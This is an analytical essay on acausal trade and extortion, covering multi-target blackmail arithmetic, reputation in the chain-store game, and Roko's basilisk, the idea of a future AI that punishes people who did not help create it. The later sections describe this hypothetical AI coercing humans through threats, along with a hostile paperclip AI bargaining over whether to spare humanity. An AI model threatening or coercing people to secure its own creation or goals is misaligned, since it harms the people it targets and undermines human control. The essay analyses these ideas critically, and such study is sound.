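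Treutlein proves that a stable division always exists when utilities are additive, meaning that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each room. This result doesn't cover the monument game, because the value of a copy there depends on how many other copies exist. The proof also assumes that a group considering leaving expects that the outsiders may form whatever efficient agreements among themselves are worst for it, though they won't go out of their way to hurt it.

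If agents instead expect outsiders to pursue their own aims, the core can be empty even with additive utilities. Treutlein proves this with the game in which A and B harm C by trading. C expects 15 if there is no general agreement and won't accept less. A and B can get 8 each without C. No combination of actions gives all three agents at least these amounts.

Treutlein suggests lowering the default outcome to what each agent could secure if the others made the efficient agreements that were worst for it. For C this is 5 instead of 15, so it could no longer object to losing 10 from A and B's deal. This change guarantees that some stable division gives everyone at least their default, but the Nash bargaining solution may still pick an unstable division, though Treutlein says the change guarantees stability. In the example where C can do little for the others, the default is still 3 each, so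 the solution is still 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, and A and B still do better without C.

The theory also leaves open how much an agent can infer from its own choice. Treutlein asks whether anyone could rigorously justify the thought "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, others like me probably will too". An agent's beliefs about the others should depend partly on what it is going to do, and the same is true of the others. So it can't fix its beliefs first and then choose the best action given those beliefs.

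### Norms instead of bargains

Andrew Critch, who published the method of group cooperation based on Payor's lemma, argued in 2023 that bargains between pairs are the wrong thing to study. A hundred civilisations form 4,950 pairs, and each civilisation would have to model the others in detail. He thinks a civilisation would do better to work out what the others broadly value and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms about what to tolerate, and enforce them by refusing certain kinds of trade. He calls the result acausal normalcy, and compares the search for such norms to what moral philosophers already do.

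Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the walls of a home or the borders of a country. The norm is to get consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing one. On a larger scale, a civilisation would ask before visiting another or filling its surroundings with copies of itself. He expects wide agreement on this because almost any agent has a boundary that it wants others to respect.

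A norm could solve two of the problems that third parties create. If everyone follows the same rule, nobody has to find a partner before someone else does. And a rule against harming outsiders would stop A and B from making the deal that leaves C worse off by 10. But A and B would each get 8 from that deal and only 6 from the wider compromise, so they have a reason to break the rule.

An embargo would have to take more than 2 from each of them. In Armstrong's rooms with separate costs, a partner who is certain to exist is worth 1/2, so more than four would have to stop trading with A. If partners exist with probability 1/2, each is worth only 1/8, and more than 16 would have to stop. Every agent that joins the embargo gives up as much as it takes away from A. It also has to predict that A will break the rule, since it will never see A do so. Critch's norms are therefore most likely to hold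 where there are many potential partners and agents give up little by following the norm.

One reader of Critch's essay doubted that powerful civilisations would have much interest in the arrangement. A weak civilisation would accept norms that protect it, but one that knew it had no equal would gain little from them. Civilisations can't be sure where they rank, which should make the strong more cautious. But the reader saw no reason why this uncertainty would exactly cancel the difference in power, and expected the norms of the strong to count for more. The same reader asked whose version of a norm would count. If earlier people valued monogamy only because it limited disease, their successors need not uphold it for those people's sake, but perhaps they should if those people valued it for itself.

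Another reader questioned Critch's proposal that reasoning could replace simulation. Agents who are already correlated can cooperate without simulating each other, but on this view the purpose of simulation is to let agents who don't reason alike respond to each other. Without it, the society of cooperators might be small.

Payor's lemma doesn't settle which norm to choose either, since it applies regardless of what a group's members have agreed to cooperate on. Two groups could each rely on it and uphold incompatible norms, much like the two kinds of CliqueBot. Critch thinks that AI systems probably wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically, and that the norms don't solve the problem of keeping these systems safe.

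### Bidding for mercy

Some writers hope that such trades could protect people from a hostile AI. The investor Will Eden suggested on Twitter that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) uses this suggestion as an example of a common mistake, the belief that agents who follow logical decision theories are friendly towards one another. David Matolcsi replies to Soares in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007.

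In the proposed trade, people elsewhere in the universe who keep control of their AI make paperclips if a hostile AI here spares the people it could have killed. The hostile AI must at least expect to gain more paperclips than it gives up. If it would lose 1 unit of paperclips by leaving the sun alone, and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone elsewhere is able and willing to make the trade, the offer must exceed 10 units.

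Other bidders can raise this price. If an agent with a 50% chance of existing offers 6 for the use of the same star, its offer is worth 3 on average, and people have to offer more than 30 to beat it. The price then depends more on what the AI could get from the next best buyer than on how little it would lose by sparing them.

But most rivals wouldn't need the sun specifically. If an AI controls a billion stars and receives fewer than a billion offers, a bidder who wants any star can have another one, and the price of the sun falls back to 10. The bidders who could still outbid humanity are those who want something that only this solar system contains, or who want people dead. If there are more offers than stars, people must beat the lowest offer that would otherwise succeed. They may well manage this, since the sun is worth far more to them than an ordinary star is to anyone else, but they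 need enough resources elsewhere to pay for it.

Further bidders could be on humanity's side. Other civilisations may fear losing control of their own AI systems, and would benefit if such systems generally spared the original inhabitants. If 20 of them each offered 2 for this, and each had a 10% chance of existing, their offers would together be worth 4 on average. This would beat the rival whose offer is worth 3, although none of the 20 could do so alone.

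## One threatener and many targets

Bob's refusal policy protects him because Alice gains nothing by pressing the button once he has refused. But if she has other targets who are watching, she may gain a lot by pressing it.

### Making an example of someone

Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets, such as a blackmailer who holds compromising photographs of each of them. He argues that when one of them resists, the extorter benefits from carrying out her threat, because the other nineteen see that she meant it. A target can't escape by proving that he never gives in. Hurting him may be her best move, because it shows the others that she acts on her threats even when doing so seems pointless.

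Suppose each of the twenty targets has $10,000, and Alice has a separate button for each. Pressing a button still costs her $500 and destroys that target's money, and she demands $1,000 from each target. If one target refuses and she presses that target's button, she gains an expected $190 for each percentage point this adds to every other target's chance of paying. She therefore comes out ahead if pressing raises that chance by more than about 2.6 points. If she would also punish any further refusals, each extra payment saves her the $500 for pressing another button, and an increase of about 1.8 points is enough.

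She may even hope that one target refuses. If she punishes that target and the other nineteen pay in full, she nets $18,500. If all twenty half doubt her and haggle her down to $900 each, she gets only $18,000.

The effect weakens as fewer targets remain. If Alice deals with her targets one at a time and five are still to come, punishing a refuser is worthwhile only if it raises each one's chance of paying by at least 10 percentage points. If only one is left, it has to raise that target's chance by at least 50. After the last target, there is no one left for a punishment to influence.

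### Threatening to walk away

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinksmanship, by which he means threatening to wreck a deal, at a loss to both sides, unless the other side improves its offer. The payoffs can look the same, but onlookers react differently. Seeing an extorter carry out a threat makes others she can reach more willing to give in to her, whereas people who are free to deal with someone else become less willing to deal with a person they see wrecking deals.

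Suppose Alice is a supplier who earns $1,000 from each of twenty customers at a price they all think fair. If she demands more from one of them and walks away when he refuses, she loses $1,000. If the news makes each of the other nineteen ten percentage points less likely to deal with her, she can expect to lose another $1,900. With the buttons, she could have expected to earn $1,900 from the same size of change in nineteen people's behaviour, after spending $500. A customer who rejects every unfair offer can therefore expect Alice to back down, but a target who rejects every threat can't.

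Armstrong admits that rejecting all unfair offers looks a lot like brinksmanship, since in both cases someone says they will end the deal unless they get their terms. Onlookers can tell the two apart only if they share an idea of what is fair. Where ideas of fairness differ, some brinksmanship can succeed, as long as onlookers don't find it excessive.

A reader objected that a dominant buyer who accepts only cut-rate prices seems to profit from brinksmanship. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible customer goes out of business if that customer refuses to buy. The deciding factor is therefore whether the people watching have other options.

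He then asks how each tactic fares with one or many threateners and one or many targets.

| Threateners | Targets | Extortion | Brinksmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | No general rule | Much the same as extortion |
| One | Many | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many | One | The target has strong reason to resist | Even less effective |
| Many | Many | Several stable patterns, hard to predict | Ineffective |

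His example of one against one is the Cold War, in which neither superpower had an audience of comparable strength and there was no clear default outcome. Alice and Bob with a single button are in a better position because their default is clear and only one of them can do harm. A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is a single target facing many threateners. It has good reason to hold out because giving in would encourage the other groups, and none of the groups has other targets to impress. When there are many on both sides, threateners want to look serious to all the targets, who in turn want to look firm to all the threateners. A threatener may then attack a target, or decide not to, for reasons unrelated to that target.

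Baumann is less sure that an audience helps the threatener. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he grants that a gangster or a school bully may gain respect by following through, but he expects it to hurt a threatener's reputation in most cases, because it deters people who might have cooperated with her. Alice's audience may include some people who would respect her for following through and others who would be deterred. If punishing one target earns her a net $1,400 from the other nineteen but loses her two trading partners worth $1,000 each, she loses money overall.

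### How many refusers it takes

Suppose that k of the twenty targets refuse whatever happens, that Alice can't tell them from the rest in advance, and that she punishes every refusal. The others pay. She then makes 1,000(20 − k) − 500k dollars, which is 20,000 − 1,500k.

| Firm refusers | Alice gains | Refusers lose in total | Payers lose in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | none present | $20,000 |
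| 1 | $18,500 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| 7 | $9,500 | $70,000 | $13,000 |
| 13 | $500 | $130,000 | $7,000 |

With thirteen firm refusers, the targets lose $137,000 in payments and damage, and Alice gains $500. With fourteen, she would lose $1,000, so if she knows the number, she threatens nobody. The threshold is one third, as in the single-target case, but here it applies to the share of targets who pay instead of the chance that Bob pays. Seven payers out of twenty is just above a third, and six is just below.

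A refusal policy cost Bob nothing when he was the only target, but it can easily ruin one target among many. If fewer than thirteen others refuse, a target who adopts the policy ends up with nothing instead of $9,000. If exactly thirteen others refuse, he is the fourteenth, and he keeps $10,000 instead of $9,000. If more than thirteen do, Alice makes no threats and his policy doesn't matter. So he gains by refusing only if the chance that exactly thirteen others refuse is more than nine times the chance that fewer do.

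The targets are playing what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone is happy to do their part if enough others do, and the difficulty is being sure that they will. Once fourteen of the twenty targets are refusers, all twenty keep their $10,000, and nobody would do better by being willing to pay. This differs from the ten-player prisoner's dilemma with a threshold, where free-riders did better than cooperators.

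Alice can withstand more refusers if she demands more money. If she demands $5,000, a target who is sure she will press still does better by paying, and the scheme stays profitable with up to eighteen refusers. But a higher demand may lead more people to refuse.

### Plea bargains and mixed groups

In an earlier post, *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong applied this reasoning to groups in which only some of the targets follow UDT. In his example, US prosecutors pile up charges that threaten an absurdly long sentence, so that the accused will admit to something smaller and avoid a trial. For this to work, they must occasionally try someone who refused the offer and have him sentenced severely. An accused person who announces that he will reject any such offer is therefore volunteering to be made an example of, rather than protecting himself.

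If every target followed UDT, they would all refuse and nobody would threaten them. In a mixed group, the UDT agents can count only on one another. If there are at least fourteen of them among Alice's twenty targets, they refuse, and she leaves everyone alone. If there are thirteen or fewer and the other targets are sure to pay, each UDT agent would lose $10,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so they pay. If the UDT agents don't know their number, they should refuse only when they are more than 90% sure that there are at least fourteen of them. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in to blackmail.

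He considers whether better information would help. If everyone were fully rational and could read everyone else's mind, the non-UDT agents would learn nothing from seeing a UDT agent suffer, so the prosecutor would have no reason to threaten the UDT agent. He doubts that either condition holds in practice.

The legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar study the same problem in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* (2009). They ask how a prosecutor with the resources for only a few trials can credibly threaten many defendants with trial. If the defendants all refused to settle, many would face no charges or get off lightly. But they can rarely coordinate a refusal, and the prosecutor can time and target her offers so that the defendants' interests conflict.

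The order in which a threatener would punish refusers can affect whether targets pay. Suppose Alice can press only one button. If all twenty targets refuse and she picks a victim at random, each has a one in twenty chance of losing $10,000, an average loss of $500, so refusing is better than paying $1,000. But suppose she numbers the targets and binds herself to punish the refuser with the lowest number. Number 1 is then certain to be punished if he refuses, so he pays. Number 2 can work this out and knows that he would be the lowest-numbered refuser, so he pays too, and so on down to number 20. Alice collects $20,000 without pressing the button.

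A firm refuser spoils this scheme for Alice if everyone knows his number. He uses up the one punishment she can carry out, so everybody after him can refuse safely. If he is number 8, only the seven people before him pay. Alice would do best to put him last, so that his refusal protects no one else.

One reader of Armstrong's post had seen estimates that 90% or more of US cases end in plea bargains, and thought the courts could never cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. He remembered reading about an attempt to organise the defendants in one court district to insist on trials, but he couldn't find out what happened.

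### Telling refusers from payers

If Alice could recognise the thirteen firm refusers and threaten only the other seven targets, she would make $7,000 instead of the $500 she makes by threatening all twenty. Readers of *Blackmail, continued* therefore suggested that even a few UDT agents could protect themselves by showing convincingly that they are UDT agents.

Such a signal has to be hard to fake, or every target would send it. It also has to convince the other targets. If Alice lets someone off, people who don't know about the signal may conclude that she lets refusers off in general. So she must be able to show the non-refusers that she can tell them apart from refusers, and a refuser's safety depends partly on what the non-refusers believe.

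How much confusion Alice can tolerate depends on how many refusers she recognises. With thirteen recognised refusers, she gains by sparing them as long as each of the other seven still has at least a 39% chance of paying. With one, she saves only $500 by sparing him, and a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the other nineteen's chance of paying cancels that saving. A lone refuser is therefore safe only if nearly everyone understands why she spared him. His own behaviour can also make it unclear that he refuses threats. A Finnish doctor commented that patients' relatives often threatened him with complaints, and that he never gave in. Sometimes, though, they demanded what he would have done anyway, and doing it looked like giving in.

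Another reader thought all this credited prosecutors with too much subtlety. He suggested that a typical prosecutor behaves like a short computer script, which no signal can affect. It threatens everyone with many charges, is reasonable with those who plead guilty, and punishes the rest as harshly as it can. Others replied that prosecutors follow this script because it works, so they would stop if it no longer did. But a small minority of refusers won't make it stop working. For that, either most of the accused must be recognisable refusers or punishing a refusal must become burdensome.

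### Defending one another

If the targets can communicate, they can share the risk of refusing. One proposal in the same discussion was a mutual defence fund whose members publicly announce their membership. To make refusing no worse than paying, the fund would have to give each victim $9,000. With ten refusers it would need $90,000, which is everything the other ten have left after paying Alice. With thirteen refusers it would need $117,000, and the remaining seven would have only $63,000. Once fourteen people have joined, Alice makes no threats and the fund pays nothing. But if it has slightly too few members to deter her, a fund that relies on its members' own money can't cover the payments it promised.

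The targets could avoid this problem by signing a pledge to refuse that takes effect only once fourteen of them have signed. Nobody risks anything by signing, because if too few sign, they are all still free to pay. The pledge works if Alice learns of it before she makes her threats and no signatory can back out.

A small minority can't use either device without help. One reader gave the example of 10 UDT agents among 1,000 CDT agents. If the CDT agents pay, Alice collects $1,000,000 and spends only $5,000 punishing the ten UDT agents. To stop her, 674 targets would have to refuse. Another reader suggested paying whoever can refuse most cheaply, whatever their decision theory. For instance, a target with $1,500 to lose would prefer to refuse if paid just over $500. But the fewer UDT agents there are, the less they can spend on this.

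Targets can also make punishment more expensive. Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it when she presses hers, her threat costs $2,500 to carry out instead of $500. If all of Alice's refusers had such a button, she would make 20,000 − 3,500k dollars, and six refusers would be enough to stop her. If instead five other people have these buttons and have bound themselves to press them each time Alice harms anyone, each punishment costs her $10,500, and two refusers are enough. But each of the five has to spend $1,000 to avenge someone else and gains nothing at the time, so they need a precommitment just as Alice does.

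Baumann treats such protection as a public good. Nearly everyone would benefit if threats were no longer worth making, so each person is tempted to leave the work and the expense to others. He expects those most exposed to threats to contribute most.

He also asks whether splitting into ten people with $1,000 each would make Bob safer. If the ten don't help one another, Alice can threaten them separately without fear of reprisals. He thinks ransomware may be an example of this. If they all retaliate for any one of them, she has less to gain from threatening each one and just as much to lose.

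The outcome also depends on whether Alice has ten buttons or one. Suppose a single button destroys something that all ten targets own together, and she will press it unless every one of them pays. If one of them is a firm refuser, the other nine gain nothing by paying, and an Alice who knows this doesn't make the threat, so a single refuser protects everyone. With separate buttons, a refuser suffers alone and protects nobody until there are enough other refusers. Baumann isn't confident that splitting up would work, and Alice could weaken it by settling for nine payments out of ten.

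### The chain-store paradox

Armstrong assumes that targets who see a punishment will expect another. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that they needn't if everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is.

*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) restates his game, in which a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the store makes 5 there. If he opens, the store can share the market and make 2, or start a price war that leaves both with nothing. The competitor prefers a shared market to staying out, and staying out to a price war.

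In the last town, the store has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market, and the last competitor knows this and opens. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every competitor opens and the store never fights. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. If it fought seven and thereby deterred the next nine, it would make 45 from those nine alone, compared with 40 from sharing all twenty markets.

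Alice is in the same position if she can't bind herself and everyone knows she dislikes spending $500. She won't punish the twentieth target, so he refuses. Punishing the nineteenth wouldn't change the twentieth's mind, so the nineteenth refuses as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, so nobody pays her.

Two papers published together found that a very small doubt reverses this result. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that the competitors think there is a slight chance that the store likes price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even one market would prove that it is ordinary.

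Their solution fits Alice's figures exactly. A target refuses only if he thinks the chance that she will press is below 10%. In equilibrium, a target with n targets left, including himself, pays if he thinks the chance that she enjoys pressing is greater than 0.1ⁿ. If everyone starts by putting that chance at one in 500, the first eighteen targets pay, and only the last two might refuse. An Alice who hates spending the $500 therefore expects $18,000. She would have got nothing if the targets had been certain that she hated spending it.

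Such a small doubt is enough because each punishment is strong evidence. A target who refuses must think it more than 90% likely that Alice won't punish him. If she does, the probability that she is the kind of person who always punishes grows more than tenfold, which can't happen many times before it reaches certainty. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, used this to derive a limit on the number of refusals. By their formula, if the targets start out believing there is a one-in-a-million chance that Alice always punishes, and she does, at most six of them will ever refuse, however many targets she has.

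That limit doesn't apply to people who would refuse even if punishment were certain. Milgrom and Roberts allow for such competitors, whose prospects elsewhere are so poor that they open a shop even though they expect a price war. The store fights them, and its reputation survives. This supports the thirteen-refuser calculation, except that an Alice who hasn't bound herself will stop punishing when the targets still to come are worth less to her than the $500 she would spend.

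Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that the store can still fight to protect its reputation when all the competitors know it is ordinary, if they aren't sure that the others know. Similarly, a target who knows Alice's real motives can still pay her because of what he thinks other targets believe.

Targets can build a reputation of their own if they meet the threatener more than once. Kreps and Wilson studied a single competitor who faces the store repeatedly and who may also be of a kind that never backs down. Each side then has a reputation to protect, so both may take losses for some time. One Bob who met Alice twenty times could fight back like this, but twenty Bobs who each meet her once could not, because none has a later meeting in which a reputation for firmness would help him.

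### When nobody sees the punishment

Armstrong sets acausal cases aside in his argument about audiences. Milgrom and Roberts say that a reputation can form only if people are unsure about one another's options or motives and can observe past behaviour. In an acausal threat, the targets observe nothing and have only their predictions of Alice's policy, which they have already made by the time she presses a button. Punishing one target can't teach the other nineteen anything, so she no longer has any reason to hope for a refusal.

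Alice may still have a reason to adopt the policy of punishing. Suppose one of the twenty targets is a firm refuser, and the other nineteen expect her to punish refusals. If she only bluffs, she saves the $500 cost of punishing the refuser. But if each of the nineteen would detect the bluff with probability d and then refuse, bluffing loses her $19,000 times d on average, so she does better to commit to punishing if d is above about 2.6%. The threshold is the same when targets can watch her punish. Here they must instead rely on a prediction that depends on what she would really do.

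The more targets refuse, the better the predictions must be for punishing to beat bluffing. If k targets refuse firmly, d must be greater than k/(2(20 − k)), which is 12.5% for four refusers, 50% for ten and about 93% for thirteen. If the targets are only guessing what threateners are usually like, their predictions don't depend on her policy, and she always does better to bluff.

Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996) raises a further problem for the threatener. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that competitors might fear a price war because the store may have committed itself to one. Adolph and Wolfstetter let the store choose its commitment, but the competitors learn of it only through a slightly unreliable report and think it unlikely that the store can bind itself at all. Commitment is then useless, and every competitor opens.

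In Alice's case, suppose the targets think there is less than a 10% chance that she can bind herself. Consider the last target whom a bound Alice would punish. An unbound Alice would have acted the same way up to that point to appear bound, so he has learned nothing about whether she is bound, and he refuses. Punishing him would waste $500, so Alice would have left him out of her plan. The same reasoning then applies to the target before him, and eventually to all of them. A report that she has bound herself doesn't help, because an unbound Alice can announce the same plan without spending anything, and targets who are sure that she wouldn't choose such a plan will assume the report is mistaken.

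This result depends on the assumption that the threatener probably can't commit. It also excludes commitments to act at random, which Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge can preserve the value of commitment in a related game. Trockel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that the store always decides how to respond to each competitor before learning whether he will open. If the competitors expect a price war and stay out, the store loses nothing by planning one, so deterrence can be an equilibrium among rational players who have no doubts about one another. Peaceful sharing is also an equilibrium. Acausal threats require the threatener to choose policies in advance, so she is closer to Trockel's store. Whether she gets her money then depends on which of the two outcomes everyone expects.

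Even if Alice can predict each target separately, she does better with a policy that ignores what she knows about individuals, like the script in the plea-bargaining discussion. If she threatened only those who would pay, the targets could predict this, and anyone able to make himself a refuser would do so, leaving her with nothing. If she instead threatens everyone and punishes every refusal, the targets who respond to incentives pay, and she still comes out ahead with as many as thirteen who refuse regardless.

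The threatener can safely make an exception for firm refusers only if nobody else could become one, for instance because firm refusers are born with a pride like Bob's that others can't acquire.

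## Many possible threateners with conflicting demands

In Armstrong's example, a government faces many terrorist groups, but it at least knows which groups exist and what they demand. In the best-known acausal threat, the threatener doesn't exist yet and may never exist, and the target has to guess what it would want.

### Roko's argument

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future benevolent AI might punish some of the people who could have helped create it. The AI would act on what humanity would want after further reflection, and it would want to exist as early as possible because of the good it could do. Roko thought it might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The people most likely to be punished would be those who had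 thought about this argument, since they could best predict the AI. Others named the idea Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing about it would supposedly put a person in danger.

Roko didn't conclude that people should pay. He concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way.

LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* restates the argument for two agents, the earlier of whom knows the later one's source code. Let Bob be alive now and let the AI come later. If Bob is certain that the AI will exist and will hurt him unless he has helped it, he has a reason to help, even though nobody has yet threatened him. Later versions drop the benevolence and assume only that the AI wants to exist. In either version, the argument that Bob should help needs six premises:

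1. The AI may well come to exist, and Bob's help would make this likelier or bring it forward.
2. It will be able to hurt him, either because he is still alive or because it can recreate him and he cares what happens to the copy.
3. It will carry out the punishment even though his choice is by then in the past.
4. Bob can predict it well enough to tell a threat it would carry out from a bluff.
5. Bob gives in to threats he believes, instead of following a refusal policy.
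6. No other possible agent would punish him for helping, reward him for refusing, or make the AI regret its threat.

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's users accepted the argument. According to *Roko's basilisk*, most users rejected it at the time, and the publications that reported otherwise, including *Slate* in 2014, cited no evidence except the ban. Yudkowsky later said he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but worried that some variant might work. He was also angry that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed would harm anyone who heard it.

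A few people did take the basilisk seriously. Roko mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had nightmares about it. Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* says that in the 2020s the thought experiment strongly influenced a group known as the Zizians, whose leader, Ziz LaSota, believes the basilisk is real. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator reported that about once a month a new user arrived frightened of such threats. The moderator also knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't worried. The moderator advised anyone in distress that more analysis tends to feed the anxiety, and that sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist are more likely to help.

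### Punishing people for a choice already made

The first objection on LessWrong was to the third premise. Once the AI exists, hurting Bob uses resources and can't change what he did. Alice solved the same problem by binding herself before Bob decided. Roko's word "precommitted" suggests that the AI does the same, but it can't, because it doesn't exist yet when Bob decides.

The AI's builders could make the commitment for it by designing it to punish people who hadn't helped. But then the builders are the threateners, and they can announce what they are doing. Without such builders, the commitment has to come from the AI's decision theory. A CDT agent would never punish Bob, but other kinds of agent might. For example, an AI that follows a logical decision theory may carry out a policy because predictions of that policy have already affected what people did, just as it may cooperate with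 a copy that has already chosen. In a 2014 discussion on Reddit, Yudkowsky accepted that most arguments against defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma also weaken this first objection.

The LessWrong user Horosphere defended the argument in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* in April 2026, and readers voted the post's score below zero. Horosphere has since withdrawn many comments on the subject and written that a post persuaded them to unshare most of their submissions. These withdrawals don't refute the argument, and the April post is the most detailed recent attempt to show that Bob should comply.

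In reply to Horosphere, a user called Tailcalled doubted that AI systems would generally come to reason in the way the threat requires. A CDT agent that can modify itself has reason to start honouring acausal deals, but only those that begin after the change, because the change can't affect earlier ones. Horosphere answered that this limit applies only if one defines usefulness causally. But the CDT agent deciding whether to change does define it causally, so the answer works only for an AI that already reasons about the past as logical decision theories do.

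Yudkowsky thought the fourth premise was a bigger obstacle. The AI, like Alice with her twenty targets, does better by bluffing unless Bob's choice depends on what the AI would really do. Yudkowsky thought nobody, himself included, knew enough about any such AI to create that dependence, even on purpose.

If punishment takes few resources, an AI can have reason to carry out its threat even when people's choices depend only weakly on its real policy. Suppose that punishing one person would use up a thousandth of what one person's help is worth to the AI, and that half of those who consider the threat refuse. A policy of punishing then uses up 0.05% of the value of one person's help for each person who considers the threat. This is better for the AI than bluffing if it raises each person's chance of helping by more than 0.05 percentage points. Bob therefore can't assume that punishment would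 take too many resources to be worthwhile. He is safe if his choice doesn't vary at all with the AI's real policy, which seems to be true of a human who has only a rough idea of a future AI.

Horosphere disagrees, arguing that Bob needs to understand only the small part of the AI's reasoning that leads it to punish, which is simple enough for a human to follow. But an AI that bluffs could start from the same reasoning as one that punishes, so understanding it doesn't help Bob tell them apart. Horosphere adds that if an AI could rationally abandon the plan at the last moment, a human who had found the argument sound would have been mistaken. That may be true, but it gives Bob another reason to doubt the argument.

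Even if people could detect a bluff, the AI would gain only if believing the threat made them help. Roko took the threat seriously and concluded that nobody should build the AI. If the threat led ten people to help and thirty equally influential people to oppose the project, the AI would have done better not to be the kind of agent that makes such threats.

### Adding a second threatener

Now suppose that Bob does believe in the threat, and that a second possible agent would punish the very act that the first demands. Let p₁ be the probability that he will suffer a harm of size h₁ from the first agent if he refuses, but not if he complies. Let p₂ be the probability that he will suffer a harm of size h₂ from the second if he complies, but not if he refuses. If complying also costs him c, it lowers his expected loss only when

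p₁h₁ > p₂h₂ + c

With no second agent, the middle term is zero, and a large enough h₁ can outweigh almost any sacrifice even when p₁ is tiny. Roko's argument relies on this.

The two versions described above already conflict. Roko's AI punishes people who know about existential risks and don't do all they can to reduce them. Horosphere describes an AI that wants people to hasten its arrival, and suggests that an AI safety researcher might resign to satisfy it. If Bob is such a researcher and resigns, he obeys Horosphere's AI and defies Roko's.

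Suppose that Bob would lose 10 units by giving up this work, and that punishment by either AI would do him 100,000 units of harm. Suppose also that he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Horosphere's AI would punish him for staying. His expected loss from staying is then 100 units. His expected loss from resigning depends on how likely Roko's AI is to punish him for it.

| Chance that Roko's AI punishes resigning | Expected loss if Bob resigns | Expected loss if he stays |
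|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.04% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.09% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.10% | 110 | 100 |

If Bob ignores Roko's AI, resigning looks ten times better than staying. If he thinks the two threats are equally likely, he should stay. The two options are equally good when the threat from Roko's AI has a probability of 0.09%, so he would have to distinguish a probability of 0.09% from one of 0.1%, for AI systems that nobody has built.

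He may have a hunch about which chance is larger even if he can't estimate either one. Suppose he knows that one chance is 0.15% and the other 0.05%, but not which is which. If he has no idea, the threats balance and he saves 10 units by staying. If he is more than 55% confident that Horosphere's AI is the likelier one, he does better by resigning. With harms of 10 million units, that threshold falls to 50.05%.

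So a second threatener doesn't automatically make refusal right. With two threateners, Bob needs some evidence about which threat is greater, and the larger the harms are, the less evidence he needs. But if Bob would obey whichever agent threatened the larger expected harm, the other agent would have a reason to threaten something worse, and then so would its rival.

### Pascal's wager and its many gods

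The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that a person who can't tell whether God exists should live as a believer, because the infinite reward for being right outweighs any loss from being wrong. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares Roko's argument with this wager, because both assume a vengeful Almighty.

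The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Another possible god might reward honest doubters, or punish people who worshipped the wrong god. With infinite stakes on both sides, a 10% chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as a 1% chance, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one god to another.

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) makes a similar objection, calling the basilisk's definition rather arbitrary. One could just as well imagine a creature that tortures the close families of those who didn't create it, or one that uses a slightly different method of torture. Each would want Bob to build it rather than the others, so even variants that punish people for the same kind of failure make conflicting demands.

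Finite harms don't cancel the way infinite ones do. If two threats are equally severe and one is twice as likely, it counts for twice as much. Horosphere relies on this and argues that the basilisk differs from the countless gods one could imagine, because it would come from the same planet as the people it threatened, perhaps within a few decades of their thinking about it, and would share a causal history with them. An AI is also more likely to want to exist than not to exist, so threats in favour of building it should be more common than threats against building it.

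This answers someone who dismisses the basilisk only because one can imagine an opposite for anything. But the agents most likely to oppose it would also come from this planet within a few decades and would also want to exist. They include a rival AI and an AI with humane values that disapproved of people who had helped create a torturer sooner. Evidence that powerful AI is coming raises both p₁ and p₂ but does little to show which is greater.

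A threat's fame affects which threats people worry about, but it probably has little effect on which AI they end up building, so the simplest version probably gains little from being the best known. Horosphere also takes the number of people disturbed by the idea as a sign that the threat would work, but grants that just as many may have resolved to refuse.

### What giving in would encourage

So far the threats have been fixed, and Bob has only had to choose between them. But if agents can predict him well enough for threats to work, they can also predict whether threatening him is worthwhile. Suppose at most one of ten possible AI systems will come to exist, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that one. Each would inflict 100,000 units of harm on anyone who hadn't worked for it, and Bob can work for only one.

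If he gives in to one of them, he loses 10 units and still faces an expected loss of 900 from the other nine, for a total of 910. If he refuses them all and they all threaten him anyway, his expected loss is 1,000. Refusing is better if his policy would lead more than 9% of them to drop their threats. The table shows how this threshold changes with the number of rivals.

| Possible threateners | Expected loss if Bob serves one | Expected loss if he refuses and deters nobody | Share he must deter for refusing to be better |
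|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 110 | 200 | 45% |
| 10 | 910 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 9,910 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

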